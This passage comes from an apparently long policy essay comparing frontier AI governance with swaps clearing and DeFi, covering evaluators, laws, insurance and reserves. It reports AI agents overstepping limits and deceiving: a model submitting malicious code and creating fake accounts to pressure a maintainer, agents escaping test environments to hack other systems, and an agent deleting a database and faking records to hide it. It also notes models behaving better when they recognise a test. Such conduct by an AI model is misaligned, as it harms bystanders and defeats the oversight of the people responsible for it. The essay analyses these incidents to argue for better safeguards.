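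Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly. That right will matter when Apollo's evidence comes from conversations. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system missed an incident, Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so, and readers would then know that something was missing but not what it was.

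### What METR could publish

Anthropic's arrangement produced its first results on 5 November, from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that using AI in research caused most of the increase.

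METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full version. White (2026), replying for the company on 4 December, refused because the information could help other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

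Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). Byrne has the better argument, because commercial secrecy justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but not from every public body. Bank supervisors routinely see information that banks would not give to a rival.

However, the number of redactions is a poor measure of an assessor's freedom. Anthropic redacted nothing from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, even though the older terms they worked under let the company veto the whole review. They had seen only an internal report, while METR's later study drew on much more sensitive data. Deeper access gives an assessor better evidence, but also more information that the company will want to keep secret.

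A published disagreement is better evidence of independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing that view. The disagreement also shows that the threshold was vague enough for two well-informed parties to read it differently.

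### Could Anthropic show METR the door?

Amodei compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last objection is the most serious, because a bank can't remove its supervisors and they can order it to change. METR can only publish its findings and report what the company redacted.

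That still gives METR more power than Chaos Labs had at Aave. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after an unfavourable report, customers and legislators would notice. But the prospect of their noticing did not stop Anthropic from ending its promise to pause.

Assessors differ in whether they accept payment from the developers they assess. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its assessors, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. If every assessor refused payment from developers, the sector would depend on donors to fund a service that developers need every month.

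The companies have reason to worry about sharing secrets with assessors. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and in May they probed its systems, according to METR (2026). METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. An assessor that holds several developers' secrets would be an attractive target, so a mature system would need security standards for assessors as well as developers.

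Evaluators have started to standardise their working conditions. Transluce will describe its terms using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions. If many evaluators refused work below that minimum, they would have the shared professional rule that Aave's risk managers lacked.

### No reserve for other people's losses

AI developers have made the least progress in setting money aside to cover harm to others. Neither the California and New York laws nor the EU's AI Act requires frontier developers to hold such a reserve, and developers have no shared fund like the one a clearinghouse keeps.

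AI developers have some insurance. The Financial Times reported in *Insurers balk at multibillion-dollar claims faced by OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies of their books, five times the $300 million reported for OpenAI.

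Anthropic could afford the settlement because it had raised a great deal of money from investors. A company can spend such money on chips before it has to compensate anyone, so the money is not a reserve. AIG also had large assets in 2008, but it had set aside very little against its swaps.

Suppose an AI agent damages thousands of businesses, which win claims of $20 billion against its developer. The developer has $8 billion left and also owes its suppliers $12 billion. If the law ranks all the claims equally, each creditor recovers 25%, so the damaged businesses get $5 billion and bear the other $15 billion. Investors would probably be reluctant to put in new money, since much of it would go to old claims.

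The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience. Such grants might prevent some accidents, but people harmed by an accident would have no right to the money. Aave's reserve, though small, was more mature in this respect because it was meant to cover a defined loss.

### The new laws

Legislators have moved faster on AI than on DeFi, partly because they can identify the companies and partly because the first state laws built on frameworks that developers had already published.

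| Rule | Start | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents; the European Commission can evaluate models and restrict their sale |
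| US executive order | June 2026 | Developers may give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to California's and New York's, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the three state laws. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual outside audits. From 2028, large developers must have an auditor, as listed companies already do. Auditors will still need something definite to check, and Cotra's point about unsettled methods applies to them too.

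The state fines are tiny for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with annual revenue of $60 billion takes in $1 million about every nine minutes. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for the same developer would be $1.8 billion.

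A small fine can still matter if a breach embarrasses the company or helps someone who is suing it. California's law also makes a developer's own published framework legally binding, much as netting statutes made the dealers' private contract dependable.

But each developer writes its own framework and can change it. California requires the developer to publish and explain any material change within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, and the law did not require the company to keep it. The law would have put more pressure on developers if it had set a minimum standard, as regulators did for margin on uncleared swaps.

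### Federal power without a published rule

The US government took its strongest action on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. This action had little to do with safety frameworks, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement and describes early access as voluntary, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

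A company can hardly ignore a power of this kind, because wilful breaches of export controls can lead to up to 20 years in prison, and losing a flagship product for 19 days probably costs more than any state fine. But developers can't prepare to meet a standard they haven't seen, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The CFTC, by contrast, published the classes of swaps that firms had to clear and gave them time to comply.

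Predictable release decisions matter for safety as well as for business. If developers knew which test result would delay a release, they could spend money early on passing the test. When the decision depends on an official's private judgment, they have more reason to spend that money on good relations with the official.

### The July test and the agents that got out

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In October, the institute described the episode in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and said that no harm had resulted.

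When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful, so its stated judgment was a poor guide to its behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the test, and the replay can't show how they would behave elsewhere.

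Anthropic published its own assessment and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Both organisations deserve credit for disclosure. But the outside assessor had run the test that went wrong, and the maintainer had never agreed to take part. If the code had caused damage, the maintainer would have had to work out whether to pursue the institute, Anthropic or both. In April, Kelp and Aave likewise had to decide who would bear a loss when it had already happened.

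OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters report from December 2026. One case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a check on the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo works as an embedded assessor, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the timing supports it.

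Cotra notes that both companies reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. In mid-September, a House committee held a briefing with both companies, METR and Hugging Face on loss-of-control incidents. METR scanned its past evaluations and by the end of August had found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders.

European officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and may open formal investigations as early as December. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the EU's large fines would not apply to the testing stage, when these incidents occurred.

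California's law has a similar weakness. It defines a critical incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not count. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they are much more common than crashes, and AI regulators would learn more from a rule that also covered near misses.

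Developers responded sensibly to these incidents, but they mostly worked out their responses afterwards. When Lehman failed, LCH.Clearnet already had assigned traders, an auction process and a fixed order for absorbing losses. AI developers have no shared procedure that specifies who must stop an escaped agent, whom to warn first, or when training may resume.

Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June shows that a developer can take a product off the market when ordered to. That is useful, but it would not help with an agent already running on someone else's computers or a model whose weights anyone can download.

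### The three sectors compared

In late 2026, AI developers were ahead of DeFi on enforceable duties and outside assessment but behind it on reserves. The swaps market was well ahead of both, although it had taken decades to get there.

| Feature | OTC derivatives | DeFi | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standard | Strong: dealers share a master agreement and a margin model | Weak: protocols share methods, but each sets its own loan limits | Partial: frameworks have similar parts, but each developer sets and can change its own thresholds |
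| Independent assessor | Strong: supervisors can examine and fine clearinghouses, though sometimes too late | Weak: protocols choose and pay their auditors and risk managers | Partial: assessors work inside two developers, which control their access and can redact evidence |
| Resources set aside | Strong: margin and default funds are in place beforehand, but central banks have had to supply cash in a panic | Partial: some protocols have reserves, but Aave's ether reserve equalled only 0.9% of the deposits it protected | Very weak: developers have some insurance and their own cash, but no shared fund |
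| Enforceable duty | Strong: American and EU law require clearing and margin for much of the market | Weak: a court has penalised one DAO, but over registration and identity checks | Partial: California and the EU can enforce duties, but state fines are small and developers write their own frameworks |
| Proven failure procedures | Fairly strong: clearinghouses have closed out large defaults, but the last stage of the waterfall is unproven | Partial: liquidation works routinely, but rescuers improvised after the rsETH theft | Weak: developers have disclosed and investigated incidents, but have no shared procedure for containing them or compensating victims |

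## Which lessons carry over to AI deployment, and which do not?

The histories of swaps and DeFi suggest four lessons for AI developers, about who bears losses, what can be learned from failures, when mandates work and what outside assessors need. All four come from markets where the main danger is losing money. AI agents can also cause other kinds of harm, so some lessons carry over only in part.

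### Can a shared reputation replace shared debts?

Swap dealers voluntarily wrote a common contract because they owed one another money, so one dealer's bad paperwork could cause another's loss. The largest dealers later chose to clear many of the trades between them. Their clients, who owed one another nothing, mostly did not clear their trades until a mandate required it. This supports the argument that firms voluntarily build shared safeguards when they bear each other's losses.

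AI developers mostly don't bear each other's losses. If one company's agent deletes a customer's records, its rivals lose nothing and may gain the customer. Developers do share a reputation, so a serious accident at one company could turn the public or a legislature against all of them.

American nuclear operators were in a similar position after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A presidential commission told the industry to police its own standards, and two months later the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* and considered its self-regulation a surprising success.

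In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling held up INPO as a model for the oil industry. According to the commission, a team of about 20 people, most of them borrowed from the industry, spends two weeks at each nuclear site every two years. INPO grades the site from 1 to 5, and its president reads the grades to the operators' chief executives in a private room. An executive whose site gets a 4 must explain why on the spot, and a 5 triggers a shutdown.

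The consultancy StoneTurn, summarising Rees, suggests calling INPO's approach "management by embarrassment". INPO also appeals to chief executives when their plant managers are stubborn, and it got the managers of the Peach Bottom plant replaced. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the United States has not had a nuclear accident since INPO's founding, though StoneTurn describes a near disaster at the Davis-Besse plant.

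The chemical industry's experience is less encouraging. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, chemical companies set up a voluntary safety programme called Responsible Care. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* describes research by Andrew King, who found that an accident at one company had been lowering other companies' share prices. The programme protected the industry's reputation, and these losses shrank after it began, but its members' safety performance did not improve.

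INPO had more than reputation behind it. It reports serious problems to the federal nuclear regulator, which has legal powers. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, argues that operators also had a financial reason to cooperate, because federal law made them one another's insurers. An operator outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to buy insurance. If Devanney is right, INPO is partly another case of firms bearing each other's losses. But operators already insured one another before the Three Mile Island accident, and it took that accident to make them act on this incentive.

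INPO's members also had less to fear from sharing information, since most American utilities sold power in their own territories. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. Newcomers are also harder to bring in, because a start-up with no plants has less to lose from a rival's accident than a utility with ten. Of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026.

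Simpson, Ortega and Trager are more hopeful in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They think groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, can play an important part in safety. But to resemble INPO, the Forum would need inspectors with access to its members' systems, and a regulator or insurer that acted on their findings, because reputation alone gives developers a reason to look safe, which takes less effort than being safe.

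### Making companies pay for one another's accidents

A legislature could create the mutual exposure that AI developers lack, as the Price-Anderson Act did for nuclear power. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act's three layers of coverage. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry together covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest.

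After a $10 billion accident, the industry would owe $9.5 billion, or $95 million per reactor if split equally among about a hundred reactors. That is enough to give every operator an interest in how the others run their plants. Five AI developers splitting the same bill would owe $1.9 billion each. They would have an even stronger reason to watch one another, but the loss would be spread much less widely. Several could also suffer the same failure at once if they train their models in similar ways.

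The cap also weakens the incentive to prevent the very worst accidents, which are the main reason for having such a scheme. After a $100 billion accident, the industry and its insurers would pay only 13.5% of the damage. Trout and colleagues point out that Price-Anderson has made a modest profit for the government, but no accident has yet reached the government's layer.

They also suggest that frontier developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its members, as nuclear operators have done. But careful developers might not want to insure careless ones, which would be the keenest to join. Compulsory membership would solve that problem, but the members would still need a way to measure how careful each developer was.

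### Failures and their causes

DeFi's record suggests that people usually fix what caused a failure but seldom prevent the next one, which has a different cause. The same happened in the oil industry. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, Congress and the industry improved tanker safety and spill response. But the Deepwater Horizon commission found that they had made too little effort to apply those lessons to deepwater drilling, which caused a larger spill in 2010.

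The US Navy did better. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost a submarine outside combat about every three years. When the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, investigators traced the flooding to a badly joined pipe, then looked further and found faults in specifications, shipbuilding, maintenance and record-keeping. Within 54 days the Navy had set up a new certification system called SUBSAFE, and it has not lost a certified submarine since.

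The Navy could learn so much from one accident because it owned every submarine and could order changes to all of them. It also separated the managers responsible for cost and schedule from the engineers who decided which designs were acceptable. An AI developer can copy that separation inside its own company, but nobody can yet order the whole sector to change.

Companies also have legal reasons not to disclose what went wrong. Trout and colleagues note that after cyberattacks, firms have suppressed investigators' findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. In anaesthesia, researchers got around a similar problem by using insurers' malpractice claims to develop better safety measures, which also reduced premiums.

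Claims data may arrive too late to guide underwriting for AI. Trout and colleagues say that it can take a year or more to influence underwriting, while the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, agents can complete tasks about eight times as long after a year. Near-miss reports would arrive sooner, so developers probably have more to gain from sharing those.

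### Mandating what already works

Regulators made swap clearing compulsory after SwapClear had shown that clearing worked. American electrical safety developed in a similar way. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and its voluntary standards gradually became part of building codes. In 1996 the laboratory published a standard for a circuit breaker that detects dangerous sparking, and three years later the national electrical code required the device. Home fires involving electrical faults fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though safer appliances and newer wiring may explain some of the fall.

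AI regulators have less to copy. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier models, and warn that some of developers' new safety practices may undermine established methods. Existing standards also differ widely. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, sets test scores that agents must reach and changes every quarter. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, will probably change about every five years and does not mention hallucination by language models. A law that required the current version of either standard could soon be out of date.

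If regulators waited for a proven model before imposing a mandate, developers could avoid the mandate for as long as they failed to produce the model. For margin on uncleared swaps, regulators first set the level of protection, and the industry then wrote the formula. A mandate can therefore come before the method if officials can specify the result they want and check whether firms have achieved it.

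For AI, that condition holds for only some duties. An inspector can check whether a developer keeps complete logs, reports near misses and can switch an agent off within an hour, so regulators could mandate these duties now. Nobody can yet check with the same confidence whether a model will try to escape human control, so duties that depend on knowing this still need research.

### What an assessor needs from its client

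Chaos Labs left Aave, complaining that its budget was too small and its liability undefined, and AI assessors work under limits on what they can publish. An assessor paid by the company it assesses may therefore need a secure budget, defined liability and a right to publish.

Assessors' budgets are more secure if the whole sector funds them. If developers with combined revenue of $50 billion paid a levy of 0.1%, assessors would have $50 million a year, and no developer could cut the sum after a bad report. INPO's members fund it in much the same way. Its board consists mainly of industry executives, but according to StoneTurn the board rarely overrules the staff.

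Assessors' liability should be capped, but at an amount above zero. Unlimited liability would drive careful firms away, while an assessor with no liability would risk only its reputation by doing a poor job. If an assessor earns $5 million from a review, a cap of perhaps $25 million for negligent work would be large enough to hurt the firm but still insurable.

INPO is an exception to the third condition because it keeps its grades secret. Secrecy may make plant staff more candid, and it is tolerable because INPO reports serious problems to a regulator that can act on them. In most places AI assessors have no such regulator, so publication matters more for them. A developer that wants a confidential review should at least let the assessor take urgent findings to a public authority without asking permission.

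### Where finance is a poor guide

Margin works because it covers losses that traders can measure in money and estimate from past prices. Ten years of trading provides about 250 examples of the ten-day price moves that margin on uncleared swaps must cover. An AI model released three months ago has no comparable record, and its predecessor's record may be of little use in assessing it. INSEAD Knowledge makes the broader point that finance has data on earlier crises and AI has none.

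Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that nothing in AI corresponds to bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. A dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss wherever the loss occurs. But an AI agent might leak medical records, send a payment to the wrong person and break a privacy law in one session, and there is no agreed way to measure these harms in a common unit. No reserve could make the leaked records secret again. Safeguards also aren't interchangeable, since a team that reviews payments cannot restore deleted files.

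A reserve can still be useful when money can't undo the harm, so the last point goes too far as an argument against reserves. Courts award money for deaths and permanent injuries. A reserve would still pay the people whose records had leaked, and a developer with its own money at stake would have more reason to prevent the leak. But a reserve cannot make a catastrophe acceptable, and in the most extreme cases there might be nobody left to compensate.

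AI accidents can also hurt people who never dealt with the developer. A swap dealer can demand margin before it trades, but someone whose records leak from a hospital's AI agent has no chance to negotiate beforehand. Swaps also harmed outsiders, including the taxpayers who paid for AIG's rescue, and those outsiders got protection only through legislation. Bystanders to AI accidents will probably need legislation too.

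A common reply is that cooperation and supervision should be easy in AI because there are so few frontier developers. The New York Fed brought fourteen swap dealers together for one meeting in 2005, and there are fewer leading AI companies than that. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that INPO had to deal with only 26 utilities, far fewer companies than the oil industry has.

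The reply works well for activity inside a frontier developer, such as testing a new model or protecting its weights. But thousands of other companies build agents on these models and decide what the agents may do, and a supervisor who knew five developers well would see little of that.

### An early-warning scheme borrowed from banking

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposes a two-layer scheme that adapts the international rules for banks to AI that developers use internally. Macro-prudential rules try to protect a whole system, while ordinary supervision looks at one firm at a time.

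In the reporting layer, anyone who finds a dangerous capability, a theft or a sign that a model is evading control sends a structured report to a government coordinator. The coordinator passes it to a group of specialists who have already agreed how to respond. If two developers report that the same trick defeats their safeguards, the coordinator can warn other developers, who might otherwise learn of it only when they are attacked.

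The buffer layer sets stricter controls for riskier models, using three scores. One estimates how much damage a model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

The first score rates autonomy and reach from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level any system in the sector has attained. The second counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with deeper access. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Poor scores lead to tighter isolation, slower release and more audits.

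The scoring of test hours would give developers a useful incentive to grant testers full access to their models. Under Mehta's provisional weights, an hour with full access counts five times as much as an hour with only the public version. If fully independent testers spent 1,000 hours on the public version, the developer would get credit for 200. It could raise that to 1,000 by giving them full access.

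The damage score is seriously flawed because it measures autonomy and reach relative to the sector's leader. A model's score falls when a rival releases something more autonomous, even though the model is as dangerous as before. If every developer doubled the autonomy and reach of its systems, no score would change. Mehta wants requirements to tighten when the sector's total score rises quickly, but that total wouldn't reflect the kind of shared build-up the scheme is supposed to catch. Two other inputs, from capability tests and benchmarks, would make up for only part of this, so fixed scales would be better.

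The word "buffer" is also misleading, because these buffers are controls and contain no money for victims. Another objection is that ratios and tiers could give false assurance if nobody can measure the underlying risk. Mehta anticipates this and answers that pilot exercises would test the scores first. The reporting layer could start without the scores. It would still need a legal basis, because neither of the two American agencies Mehta suggests has a mandate to collect such reports. It would also need limits on how the reports are used, because a government could exploit them to pressure companies.

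### Many agents with the same flaw

Nagaraj and Lee are mainly concerned with what happens when many companies' agents run on one underlying model. They begin with a single agent. If it has a probability *h* of doing something harmful at each step, the probability that it does so at least once in *T* steps is

1 – (1 – *h*)^*T*

With a risk of one in a thousand per step, the chance of at least one failure is about 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200. The paper describes this increase as more than proportional, but the formula gives slightly less than double. The expected harm also depends on how severe and reversible the action is and how far its effects reach. A successful attack can worsen all of these together by causing harmful actions, hiding them and giving the agent access to more systems. Multiplying separate averages would therefore underestimate the danger.

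The same problem is worse across many companies. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an agent with a 1% chance of failing in a given year.

| Models in use | Average failures a year | What a bad year looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Each company has its own, and failures are unrelated | 10 | Around 20 failures |
| All share one, and a flaw affects everyone | 10 | 1,000 failures, about one year in 100 |
| Three models divide the market equally | 10 | At least 333 failures, about three years in 100 |

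Adding more companies makes the first row more predictable, but not the second. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring and quick responses can't remove the shared risk in the second row, and that regulators should limit dependence on any one model in advance. They add that using different models may not be enough, because agents that copy one another's judgments under stress can all make the same mistake without sharing any code.

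The paper's warning about shared models is convincing, but its claim that only prevention works depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, yet a bank clerk who must approve a large transfer before it leaves does intercept one. If the clerk's approval counts as prevention, the claim is partly true by definition. The paper also acknowledges that its numbers are illustrative. Spreading business across more models also has a drawback if the additional ones are less thoroughly tested.

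### What insurers cover and what they exclude

Most insurance for AI agents is unintentional. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents came from policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. A company whose agent makes a costly mistake may have a claim under its cyber or professional liability policy, but it may have to go to court to find out whether it is covered.

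Insurers have begun to close this gap by excluding AI. Standard forms that took effect in January 2026 let American insurers remove generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such forms.

A few specialists now sell explicit cover for harms such as made-up answers, leaked data and copyright infringement, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues think the largest users will need 10 to 100 times that, and believe insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they share data and standards. Trout and two co-authors work for a company that insures AI agents and publishes the AIUC-1 standard, so they have an interest in a large market.

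Insurance could improve safety as well as pay for accidents. More than 500 firms in Britain offer to check AI systems, but few if any hold national accreditation, and a firm that misses a flaw does not pay for the damage. Because an insurer does pay, it has a reason to demand good tests and charge careless customers more.

That incentive is weakest for the shared flaws that worry Nagaraj and Lee. An insurer that sold $1 million of cover to each of the 1,000 companies in the table could expect to pay about $20 million in a bad year if their failures were unrelated, and $1 billion if they all used the same faulty model. Three providers supply the models behind over 80% of deployments. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses that originate in the underlying model, at least for now. This is sensible for the insurer, but it would leave customers without cover when a faulty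 model hurt them all at once. Someone else, such as a compulsory pool of developers, would have to insure those losses.

### Releasing an agent that pays bills

Suppose a frontier developer is about to release an agent that reads invoices and pays suppliers. The developer hopes to sign up 10,000 businesses, and each business's agent may spend up to $20,000 a day without human approval. If one flaw affected every customer, the businesses could together lose $200 million in a day.

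Before release, the developer should commit to bearing some of those losses, since its rivals won't. It could promise in its contracts to repay money that the agent misdirects, and back that promise with cash in a trust. A $50 million insurance policy would cover the worst day for 2,500 customers, provided it did not exclude flaws in the underlying model. To serve all 10,000, the developer would need another $150 million. It could also propose an agreement with its rivals to warn one another of successful attacks within hours, which would require little of them.

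The company should look beyond the immediate causes of other companies' failures. Trout and colleagues describe how Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite an order to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. Preventing agents from deleting databases would not solve the more general problem that an agent may ignore an instruction. The payment system itself should therefore enforce the $20,000 limit, and the agent should be unable to edit its own logs.

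The developer can borrow some controls that banks use. It could hold every payment to a new account for 24 hours, which gives people time to cancel mistaken payments. It should also pay an assessor two years' fees in advance, cap the assessor's liability and agree in writing that the assessor may publish its findings and warn a regulator directly.

The first release might go to 200 customers, with at most $4 million at risk each day. The developer should then rehearse a shutdown and time it. A fast shutdown is useful, but an agent could spend its daily limit in minutes, so the limit protects customers more. The person who decides whether to stop the agent or admit more customers should not earn a bonus from sales. The number of customers should grow only as the trust fund grows and the assessor reports that the controls work.

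Suppose that forged invoices then fool the agents of 300 customers, who send $6 million to thieves. The developer cancels the $4 million of payments still on hold. The other $2 million has gone to accounts the thieves opened months earlier while posing as genuine suppliers. The developer stops every agent, warns its rivals and repays the customers from the trust, without first arguing over who was at fault. Its investigators examine the model, the invoices and the developer's decision to launch. They also check emails and supplier websites, because a thief could plant false instructions there next time.

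A rival that skips the 24-hour hold can offer faster payments and may win customers. The developer therefore has a reason to give regulators its results, including evidence that the hold would have saved $4 million by then, and ask them to require the hold for everyone. Regulators can sensibly make a practice compulsory once it has been tested in this way.

The trust can repay stolen money, but it can't retrieve suppliers' personal details if the agent also sent those to the thieves. The developer had to deal with that risk before launch by giving the agent access only to the records it needed to pay a bill.
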